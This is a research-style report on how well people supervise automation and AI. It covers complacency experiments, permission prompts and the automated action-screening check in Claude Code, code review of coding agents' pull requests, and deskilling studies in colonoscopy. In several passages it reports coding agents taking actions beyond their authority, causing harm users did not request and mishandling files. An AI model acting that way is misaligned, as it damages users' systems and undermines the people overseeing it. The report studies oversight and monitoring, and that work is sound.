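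Training may also fail because it addresses the wrong cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead investigators, since several mechanisms produce errors that look like over-reliance. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the software did not mark may have skipped that part of the image. Another may have examined the same spot, found it doubtful, and treated the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless. Being told to look more carefully could help the first radiologist but would do little for the second, who needs to know how often the software misses cancers of that kind.

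### Where in the chain from information to action the harm appears

A common scheme for describing how much of a job is automated divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software for the clinic could find the patient's recent test results, work out that the kidneys are clearing a drug slowly, recommend a lower dose, or send the patient the new dose. The degree of automation is higher when a machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

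A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse.

The average correlation between the amount of automation and performance was 0.51 when the automation worked properly, but −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of what was happening in the system also tended to decline as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.29. The researchers named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

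The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that harm is most likely when a machine begins to choose the action, since people who choose for themselves have to keep track of the situation. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so there is little evidence for the −0.90 figure. The researchers' conclusion about when harm is most likely is a plausible hypothesis with some support.

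If the hypothesis is right, the clinic has bought the riskier kind of tool, because its complete drafts already include a dose. A tool that displayed the kidney results next to an empty reply box would save less time, but the nurse would choose the dose. However, the experiments in the meta-analysis tested how well people cope with complete failures that force them to take over. They don't show how well people notice a failure that gives no sign of itself, such as a wrong dose in a well-written draft.

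Few of the original studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings based on whether differences were statistically significant. A large difference and a small one could therefore count the same. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such rankings can support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness, and they look separately at the findings from complex work environments. Most of the 18 experiments used students. The researchers did not find that the trade-off differed for experts, but only three experiments tested them.

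### How the quality of AI changes human effort

In aviation studies, the automation was usually a simple aid with scripted failures. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people also work less hard when they know that an AI system is good. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform to screen 44 applications each for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which choices were correct.

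Recruiters were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three systems. One system was always right, one was right about 85% of the time and one about 75%. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, and found out after each one whether they had been right. They then judged the 32 applications that counted, without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click to reveal each part of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure how much they read as well as how long they took.

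Recruiters with the 85% system followed its advice more often than those with the 75% system and spent less time on each application. They also clicked less, though that difference was less clear. Both groups were more accurate than recruiters without AI, and recruiters with the perfect system were the most accurate. Recruiters with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system, but the difference was statistically significant only on a score that accounted for how confident they were in each decision, not on the number of correct decisions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that better AI reduces effort than that it worsens decisions.

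More experienced recruiters accounted for much of the pattern, doing better than less experienced ones with the 75% system but worse with the 85% or the perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their greater tendency to think independently, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it never is. Using an expert reader therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, even if the expert reads more critically.

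Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how a reasonable person could make more mistakes with better AI. In the model, a recruiter can either follow the AI or make an effort and get the answer right every time. Suppose the recruiter dislikes the effort as much as a 10% chance of a wrong decision. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the recruiter makes the effort and gets every decision right. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the recruiter follows it and is also wrong 5% of the time. The recruiter is better off with the better AI, because a 5% chance of a mistake is less unwelcome than the effort, but the employer, who does not feel the effort, gets worse decisions.

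Real recruiters are sometimes wrong even when they try. Dell'Acqua notes that in a more realistic model, the number of correct decisions would still fall at first as the AI improved, but a good enough AI would outperform recruiters who try without its help. The result applies to a middle range, where the AI is good enough to discourage checking but still wrong often enough for checking to matter.

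### Is it sensible to check a reliable machine less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers used the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, reports their complaint that the word serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They reasoned that a person with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so how often to look at each one should depend on how quickly it can change, how likely it is to go wrong and how much harm a missed problem would do. A machine that rarely fails should therefore be checked less often than one that fails often.

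Even someone who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge stayed in its red zone for only 10 seconds if nobody responded. A person who glanced at it every 30 seconds would miss two-thirds of these events, yet 30 seconds might be the right interval if the other tasks were important enough. A low detection rate therefore does not by itself show that anyone was careless. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Someone who looked more often than they should have would be too sceptical and would be neglecting other tasks.

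The argument applies to the clinic. Suppose a nurse can compare a draft with the patient's record in one minute, and always catches a wrong dose by doing so. If 5% of drafts contain a wrong dose, the nurse finds one every 20 minutes of checking on average, but if 0.1% do, finding one takes nearly 17 hours. Once errors are rare enough, the nurse would help patients more by spending that time on something else.

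Some of the evidence does not fit this reading well. If Skitka's students had moved their attention from the gauges to something more useful, they should have steered better than students without the aid. Their steering was not significantly better, and they did not find the work easier or report less effort. The students who followed wrong instructions also had instruments on the same screen that they knew were always right, so checking would have taken very little effort. The pilots who shut down an engine acted against their own view of what was safe.

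A researcher could separate the two interpretations more directly by recording what people look at. In a simulated plant, for example, the researcher can list the readings a person needs to confirm the machine's diagnosis and count how many the person opens. Experiments of this kind suggest that people follow wrong advice in three ways. Some do not open all the relevant readings, which could be a sensible way to save attention. Some see the contradictory reading and discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. Saving attention does not explain the last two, since the person has already taken the time to look.

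Changing the stakes would also help show whether people are complacent. If they are weighing the effort of checking against the harm from a mistake, they should check more when mistakes become more harmful, and less when they have something more valuable to do. If the machine gets worse without warning, they should start checking again about as fast as the new failures justify. People who kept skimming under all these conditions would be complacent by Moray and Inagaki's own standard.

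How much checking makes sense also depends on whose interests count. A nurse does the checking, but a wrong dose mostly harms the patient, so a level of checking that makes sense for a busy nurse may be too low for the patient. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study may have been in the nurse's position, since their bonus was small compared with what a bad hire could cost an employer.

Both readings predict that detection will fall as the machine improves, so an evaluator has to allow for that whichever is right. But they imply different remedies. If nurses are making a sensible choice, the clinic can change it by making checks quicker, giving nurses more time or rewarding them for the mistakes they find. If they are looking at the evidence without taking it in, more time may not help, and the clinic would do better to change the task so that they must work out the dose themselves.

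### From short experiments to long careers

Parasuraman and colleagues' participants spent two hours on the simulation, Skitka's students spent a little over an hour and Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about an hour. Complacency that appears within 20 minutes has time to develop during a two-week trial if nurses also do their other work. The detection rate from a realistic trial may therefore already reflect the early part of its decline.

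It is harder to say what happens after that. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters spent less time on the last 16 of the 32 applications that counted, but their accuracy hardly changed. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, months without a visible failure should make people less attentive. Skitka's aid, by contrast, was wrong on 12 events in 100, so students who noticed its errors were often reminded that it could fail.

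Professionals have some advantages over laboratory participants. They know the work, may be held responsible for mistakes, and have time to learn the machine's weak points. The experiments show that attention can shift quickly and instructions alone do little to prevent this. Researchers have to observe people who use the same system every day to find out how far attention shifts over months of ordinary work.

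## What happens to approvals and code review over months of use

Software developers provide the fullest record of people supervising the same AI every day. Many now work with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, and their tools log approvals, comments and interruptions. Researchers can use these logs to see how checking changes over months. The logs are less useful for judging whether the checks work, because they don't record errors that went unnoticed.

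### How a person supervises a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in an online shop's payment page. The agent may begin by presenting a plan, which the developer can accept or reject. It then takes many small steps, such as editing a file or running a command. It shows a permission prompt before some of these steps, and the developer allows or refuses each one. The developer can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. The finished code usually goes into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. Someone normally reviews the pull request before merging it into the product.

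A pull request shows the new code but not everything the agent did while writing it. If the agent deleted customer records or opened a file of passwords, the code may still look normal. The permission prompt is the developer's chance to stop such an action, but people who read code carefully do not necessarily read prompts carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of the developers in this group, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures may be higher or lower.

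According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common kind of approval prompt is a raw command on a single line, which gives people much less information to judge than a plan or file edit does. The command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not make the consequences clear.

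### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest body of data on permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval for every file it wrote and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

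People could have approved 97% of commands without being careless. If 97% of the commands were safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share, and Anthropic acknowledges that most were probably routine. The rejected plans show that users object when they have something substantial to read. But a developer may reject a plan for being slower or less elegant, so the rates for commands and plans don't measure the same kind of judgement.

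Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people would catch. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, a model that screens each action before the agent takes it. The check blocked 937 of them (89%).

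Testers who were shown the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt after seeing it many times. However, each tester was shown only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The sessions also don't show whether a developer who has stopped reading prompts by the fiftieth starts reading them again the next morning.

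The low starting point matters more than the decline. When detection falls from 17% to 5%, the share of dangerous commands that get through rises by about a seventh, from 83% to 95%. An evaluator who had measured these testers only when they were freshest would still have found them to be a very weak check.

Human approval would also have added little to the automated check. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

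These numbers may not apply directly to developers at work. Anthropic was testing its own product against the practice it wanted to replace. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command and less sense of what was normal for the project. A developer whose own files were at risk might well have caught more. But the test was more realistic than most in one respect, because each tester saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

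The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That sample is small, but the result suggests that real cases may be harder to catch than the planted ones.

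Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and flagged sessions are not typical.

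An experiment by Yan suggests that the weakness is not confined to one company's product. In the experiment, described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. But people who wrote rules in advance blocked even fewer such actions than people who approved actions one at a time, so replacing prompts with users' own rules would not necessarily help.

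### The end of per-action approval as the default

Many users had stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw.

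On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check, called auto mode, would become the default. From August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans used it unless the user had chosen another setting. Large organisations and customers using the model through other services still had to opt in at first. In an update on October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. In this mode, the agent proceeds without asking if the check allows an action. If the check blocks the action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

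The product's developer removed the approval step, so a July safety evaluation that relied on a person approving every command would have been out of date for many users by mid-August, even if neither the model nor its users had changed. If the automated check works nearly as well in practice as in the experiment, the change made most users safer, and an evaluation that assumed attentive approval had overstated how safe they were before.

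Auto mode may leave some users worse off. In its earlier post, Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The remaining prompts come after the check has found something suspicious, so users face fewer but harder decisions, much as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

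With fewer prompts to answer, developers depend more on reviewing the finished code. Anthropic reports that engineers at Adobe and the self-driving vehicle company Nuro now receive completed pull requests from agents running in auto mode. At Nuro, agents work overnight and the pull requests are ready by morning.

### How well people check finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find mistakes in an agent's finished code. Thirty-six participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that failed the study's automatic checks (a visible failure) and one that passed them but broke one of the requirements (a silent defect). The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

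Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed which code needed another look.

Most participants who missed the defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but the extra work often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges, and it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect,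 but in five of these they did not recognise what it meant. An evaluator who counted tests or mouse clicks would have overestimated how much of this checking was useful.

After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51%), up from 10 of 36 (28%). They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. One participant reported checking more thoroughly after learning about a failure, because it suggested that the questions might contain a trap.

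A visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Developers at work may catch more errors than the participants did, because they know their own code and care what happens to it. One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. But developers may catch fewer if their agents are wrong less often than the study's agent, which was wrong in four of the six tasks, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Months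 of using agents may therefore teach people less about checking code than writing code does, although the study did not follow anyone for months.

### Seven months of reviews on GitHub

To study changes over a longer period, researchers have used GitHub, where many software projects store their code and review pull requests in public. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

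The researchers sorted the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into ten groups. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the earliest group and 42.4% in the latest. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews contained comments but no verdict. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

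Because these groups pool all the reviews, they give more weight to people who reviewed a lot. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller increase, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The typical agent pull request did not get smaller, so having less to read does not explain why reviewers approved more of them. Reviewers also did not become more lenient towards everyone, since the approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, when it was about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents.

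The study did not measure the quality of the code. All four of its main agents received updates during 2025, and reviewers should approve more of an agent's work if it contains fewer mistakes. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts somewhat against the updates as an explanation. But experience can improve the code too, because a reviewer who also gives the agent its tasks may learn which ones it does well and how to describe them.

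Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. This is suggestive, but the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved, since reviewers normally comment to point out problems. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was probably spent waiting in a queue, so it does not show how long anyone spent reading.

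A follow-up on the same reviews weakens the case for habituation. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) again found that approvals rose, but described the effect as small. They had expected comments to become vaguer as reviewers lost interest. Experienced reviewers did write fewer comments, but their comments remained about as long, as specific and as likely to request a particular action. These reviewers may have been skimming some pull requests and reading others properly, or reading everything and finding less to correct.

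### Signs that oversight increased

Other records from the same website suggest the opposite. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected the full histories of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 50% of merged agent pull requests had received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this share had fallen to between 12% and 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by people. The median time to merge agents' work also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026.

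These figures count any trace of human review, whether a close reading or a single click. Half of the agent pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of those written by people. Often the only person involved was the one who had set the agent to work, and whether that counts as independent review depends on who is considered the author. If the agent is considered the author, someone else reviewed 65.5% of agent pull requests in the average project, compared with 48% of human ones. If the person who instructed the agent is considered the author, the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible, and conclude that such records can show that review is changing but not why.

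Experienced users of Claude Code also seem to change how they supervise it, rather than just supervising less. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

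Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since a person who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions several. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the product started everyone on manual approval at the time. The study included only people who joined since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

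People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's analysis, the most common reason was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed.

### How the findings can all be true

The two GitHub studies can both be right, because Agarwal and colleagues measured how many changes get a review, while *Habituation at the Gate* examined how individuals behave when they review. A project can start requiring a review for every change while its most experienced reviewers grow less critical. The studies also cover different periods, since the reviews in *Habituation at the Gate* end in July 2025, before most of the increase in coverage.

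The overall detection rate is the share of faulty changes that get a review multiplied by the share of faults that reviewers catch in them. Suppose that projects reviewed 50% of agent changes at first and 86% later, and that reviewers caught 60% of the faults in those changes at first and 45% later. The two catch rates are invented. Overall detection would still rise from 30% to about 39%, and it would fall only if the later catch rate were below about 35%. This assumes that faulty changes are as likely to get a review as sound ones.

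The findings on prompts and interruptions are compatible too. If answering prompts catches as few dangerous commands as it did among Anthropic's testers, a developer loses little by switching them off and may gain by watching the agent instead. But interrupting works better for some errors than others. A developer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong page can stop it and undo the edits, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reacts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

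The average interruption rate could also hide a difference among people who approve everything automatically. Some may be watching closely, while others may be away from their computers. Safety depends partly on how many are away and what their agents have permission to do.

The evidence that human checks are weak is therefore strongest for permission prompts, where an experiment measured detection directly. For pull requests, the evidence shows that reviewers' behaviour changes, but not whether they catch a smaller share of faults.

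### Habituation or justified trust?

Reviewers may approve more of an agent's work because they have become habituated to the task, regardless of the work's quality, or because its past work justifies trust. In both cases they write fewer comments and ask for fewer changes, so researchers cannot distinguish habituation from justified trust by counting approvals.

Suppose a reviewer approved 30% of an agent's pull requests in January and 40% in July. To find out whether the code improved or the reviewer's standard slipped, researchers could give the pull requests from both months to equally skilled developers who had never worked with the agent, without revealing which month each came from. If the newcomers also approved more of the July work, the code had probably improved. If they approved the same share of both, the original reviewer's standard had probably slipped. Researchers could also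 give the original reviewer changes similar to those rejected in January and see how many the reviewer now approves.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* names a different measure, the rate of defects that appear after merging, as the cleanest test. This rate would show whether users are getting worse software, but it would not fully show whether reviewers have become less careful, because a better agent can make up for weaker checking. If a later version of the agent then made more mistakes, the reviewers would be less likely to catch them.

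People whose trust is justified should also keep checking most closely where mistakes would do the most harm, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Among the projects that merged some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time and their bug fixes 25% of the time, which could be a sensible way to divide limited attention. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers working on safety-critical systems approved six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also less careful, with 70% often approving some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used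 agents, which suggests it doesn't arise only because heavy users hear about more problems.

People's trust in an agent should also change with its results. The closest example is Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so any mistake that both it and the staff missed would have counted as a success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, participants who had just seen the agent fail seemed to relax after a single correct answer, which is too little evidence to justify trusting it again.

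Some tools learn from past approvals when to stop prompting for permission. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A tool that treats it as a preference will remove the prompts people approve most often, both for commands that are always safe and for commands that people have stopped reading.

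## What long use does to workers' skills

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do or judge a task unaided because a machine now does it. A reviewer who has stopped reading closely can resume the next day, but lost skill has to be relearned. Researchers look for deskilling by measuring unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the AI system. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

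### Three explanations for worse work without AI

Suppose the clinic's model is out of service for a week, and the nurses choose wrong doses more often than nurses did before the clinic bought it. Nurses who have worked there for years may have forgotten how to work out doses. Nurses who joined after the model arrived may never have learned. Or all the nurses may still know how to work out doses but have lost the habit of checking, and so try less hard.

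The clinic needs more than one test to tell whether nurses who score poorly without the model have lost the skill, never had it, or are trying less. If it tested its nurses before it bought the model, it can compare each nurse's old and new scores, which will show a loss only in people who once had the skill. To check effort, it can announce another test and reward correct answers. Nurses who had been trying less should improve immediately, while those who have forgotten the doses, or never knew them, should not. The clinic can also leave the model off for a month. Effort should return within days. Nurses whose skill has faded usually regain it faster than they first learned it, while those who never had it need the full training.

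*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 new learners who did programming tasks with AI and 26 who did them without. On a quiz right after the session, the AI group scored 41% and the other group scored 53%. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI group had learned less during the session rather than forgotten faster.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals get worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Many patients have none, so even a doctor who missed nothing would score below 100%. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely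 to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were in a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

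Before they had AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be small. The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In the 734 examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3%, higher than the doctors' rate without AI in the same months but lower than their rate before they had AI.

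Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This explanation is about effort, although the paper's title refers to deskilling. They also cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across the image when AI was marking it. Their own study included no test that could distinguish reduced effort from lost skill.

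### What else changed in Poland

In a before-and-after study, anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free places for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may have changed their habits instead.

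The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for these differences but not for everything that brings a patient to a clinic, and the records lacked a reason for more than a third of the examinations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to an examination without AI. Zhou also notes that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Shorter inspections would suggest hurry or reduced effort rather than lost skill.

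Some of the study's other results do not fit well with the explanation that doctors searched less carefully. A doctor who searches less carefully should miss some of the adenomas in patients who have several. But in patients with at least one, doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas before the AI arrived and 1.92 afterwards. They also found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to settle the matter, but they are what we would expect if fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

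The researchers seem to have become less confident. In comments that The Hospitalist published, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, they and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to several letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for clinical studies to test whether the effect is genuine.

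### Later studies of the same question

The closest thing to a replication found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, almost none of the less experienced doctors' gain between the first and last phases remained, so they had not learned much from using AI.

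Given the study's margin of error, the experienced doctors' unaided rate could have dropped by about five points or risen by about two. The two studies also tested doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the last measurement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may last only while doctors are using AI, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. But the experienced doctors averaged 174 examinations each in the last phase, so they could also have lost some skill and regained it within a few weeks.

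A Japanese study counts more directly against the Polish result, because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, praises it but notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

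Together, these studies make it doubtful that a few months of AI use destroys an experienced doctor's ability to find adenomas. They do not settle whether doctors become less careful on days without AI.

### Why a trial can overstate the benefit of AI

If the Polish effect is real, it creates a problem for trials in which the same doctors work both with and without AI, because using AI lowers the unaided performance that serves as the baseline. In the Polish figures, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI appears to add 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI is still 3.1 points lower than the 28.4% they achieved before it arrived. Assigning patients at random does not solve this problem, because it makes the two groups of patients similar but does not reverse the change in the doctors who treat both.

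Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit in earlier trials, 20 of which showed an average gain of 8.1 points. Zhou objects that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing doctors who have AI with doctors who have never had it. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) came close to this in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* by randomly selecting which hospitals and clinics in the US veterans' health system would receive AI first. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that had to wait. The difference between these changes is 4.9 percentage points, so AI improved detection even when the comparison group was unaffected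 by it.

The gain is smaller than the average in the earlier trials. This may be because those trials overstated the benefit, or because doctors at the veterans' sites could leave the AI off. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that about three-quarters of survey respondents said they used the AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations. The study did not test whether doctors had become worse at colonoscopy without it.

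### Pilots and accountants after years of automation

Older research on automation covers periods much longer than three months. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

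The pilots had no earlier test scores for comparison, so the study cannot separate skill they had lost from skill they never had. It suggests that physical and mental skills may fade at different rates. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and co-authors cite other research as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Both findings can be true, since a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still fly adequately. The mental skills are the closer comparison for people who check AI output. A nurse reading a draft has to keep the patient's condition in mind, much as a pilot has to keep track of the aircraft's position.

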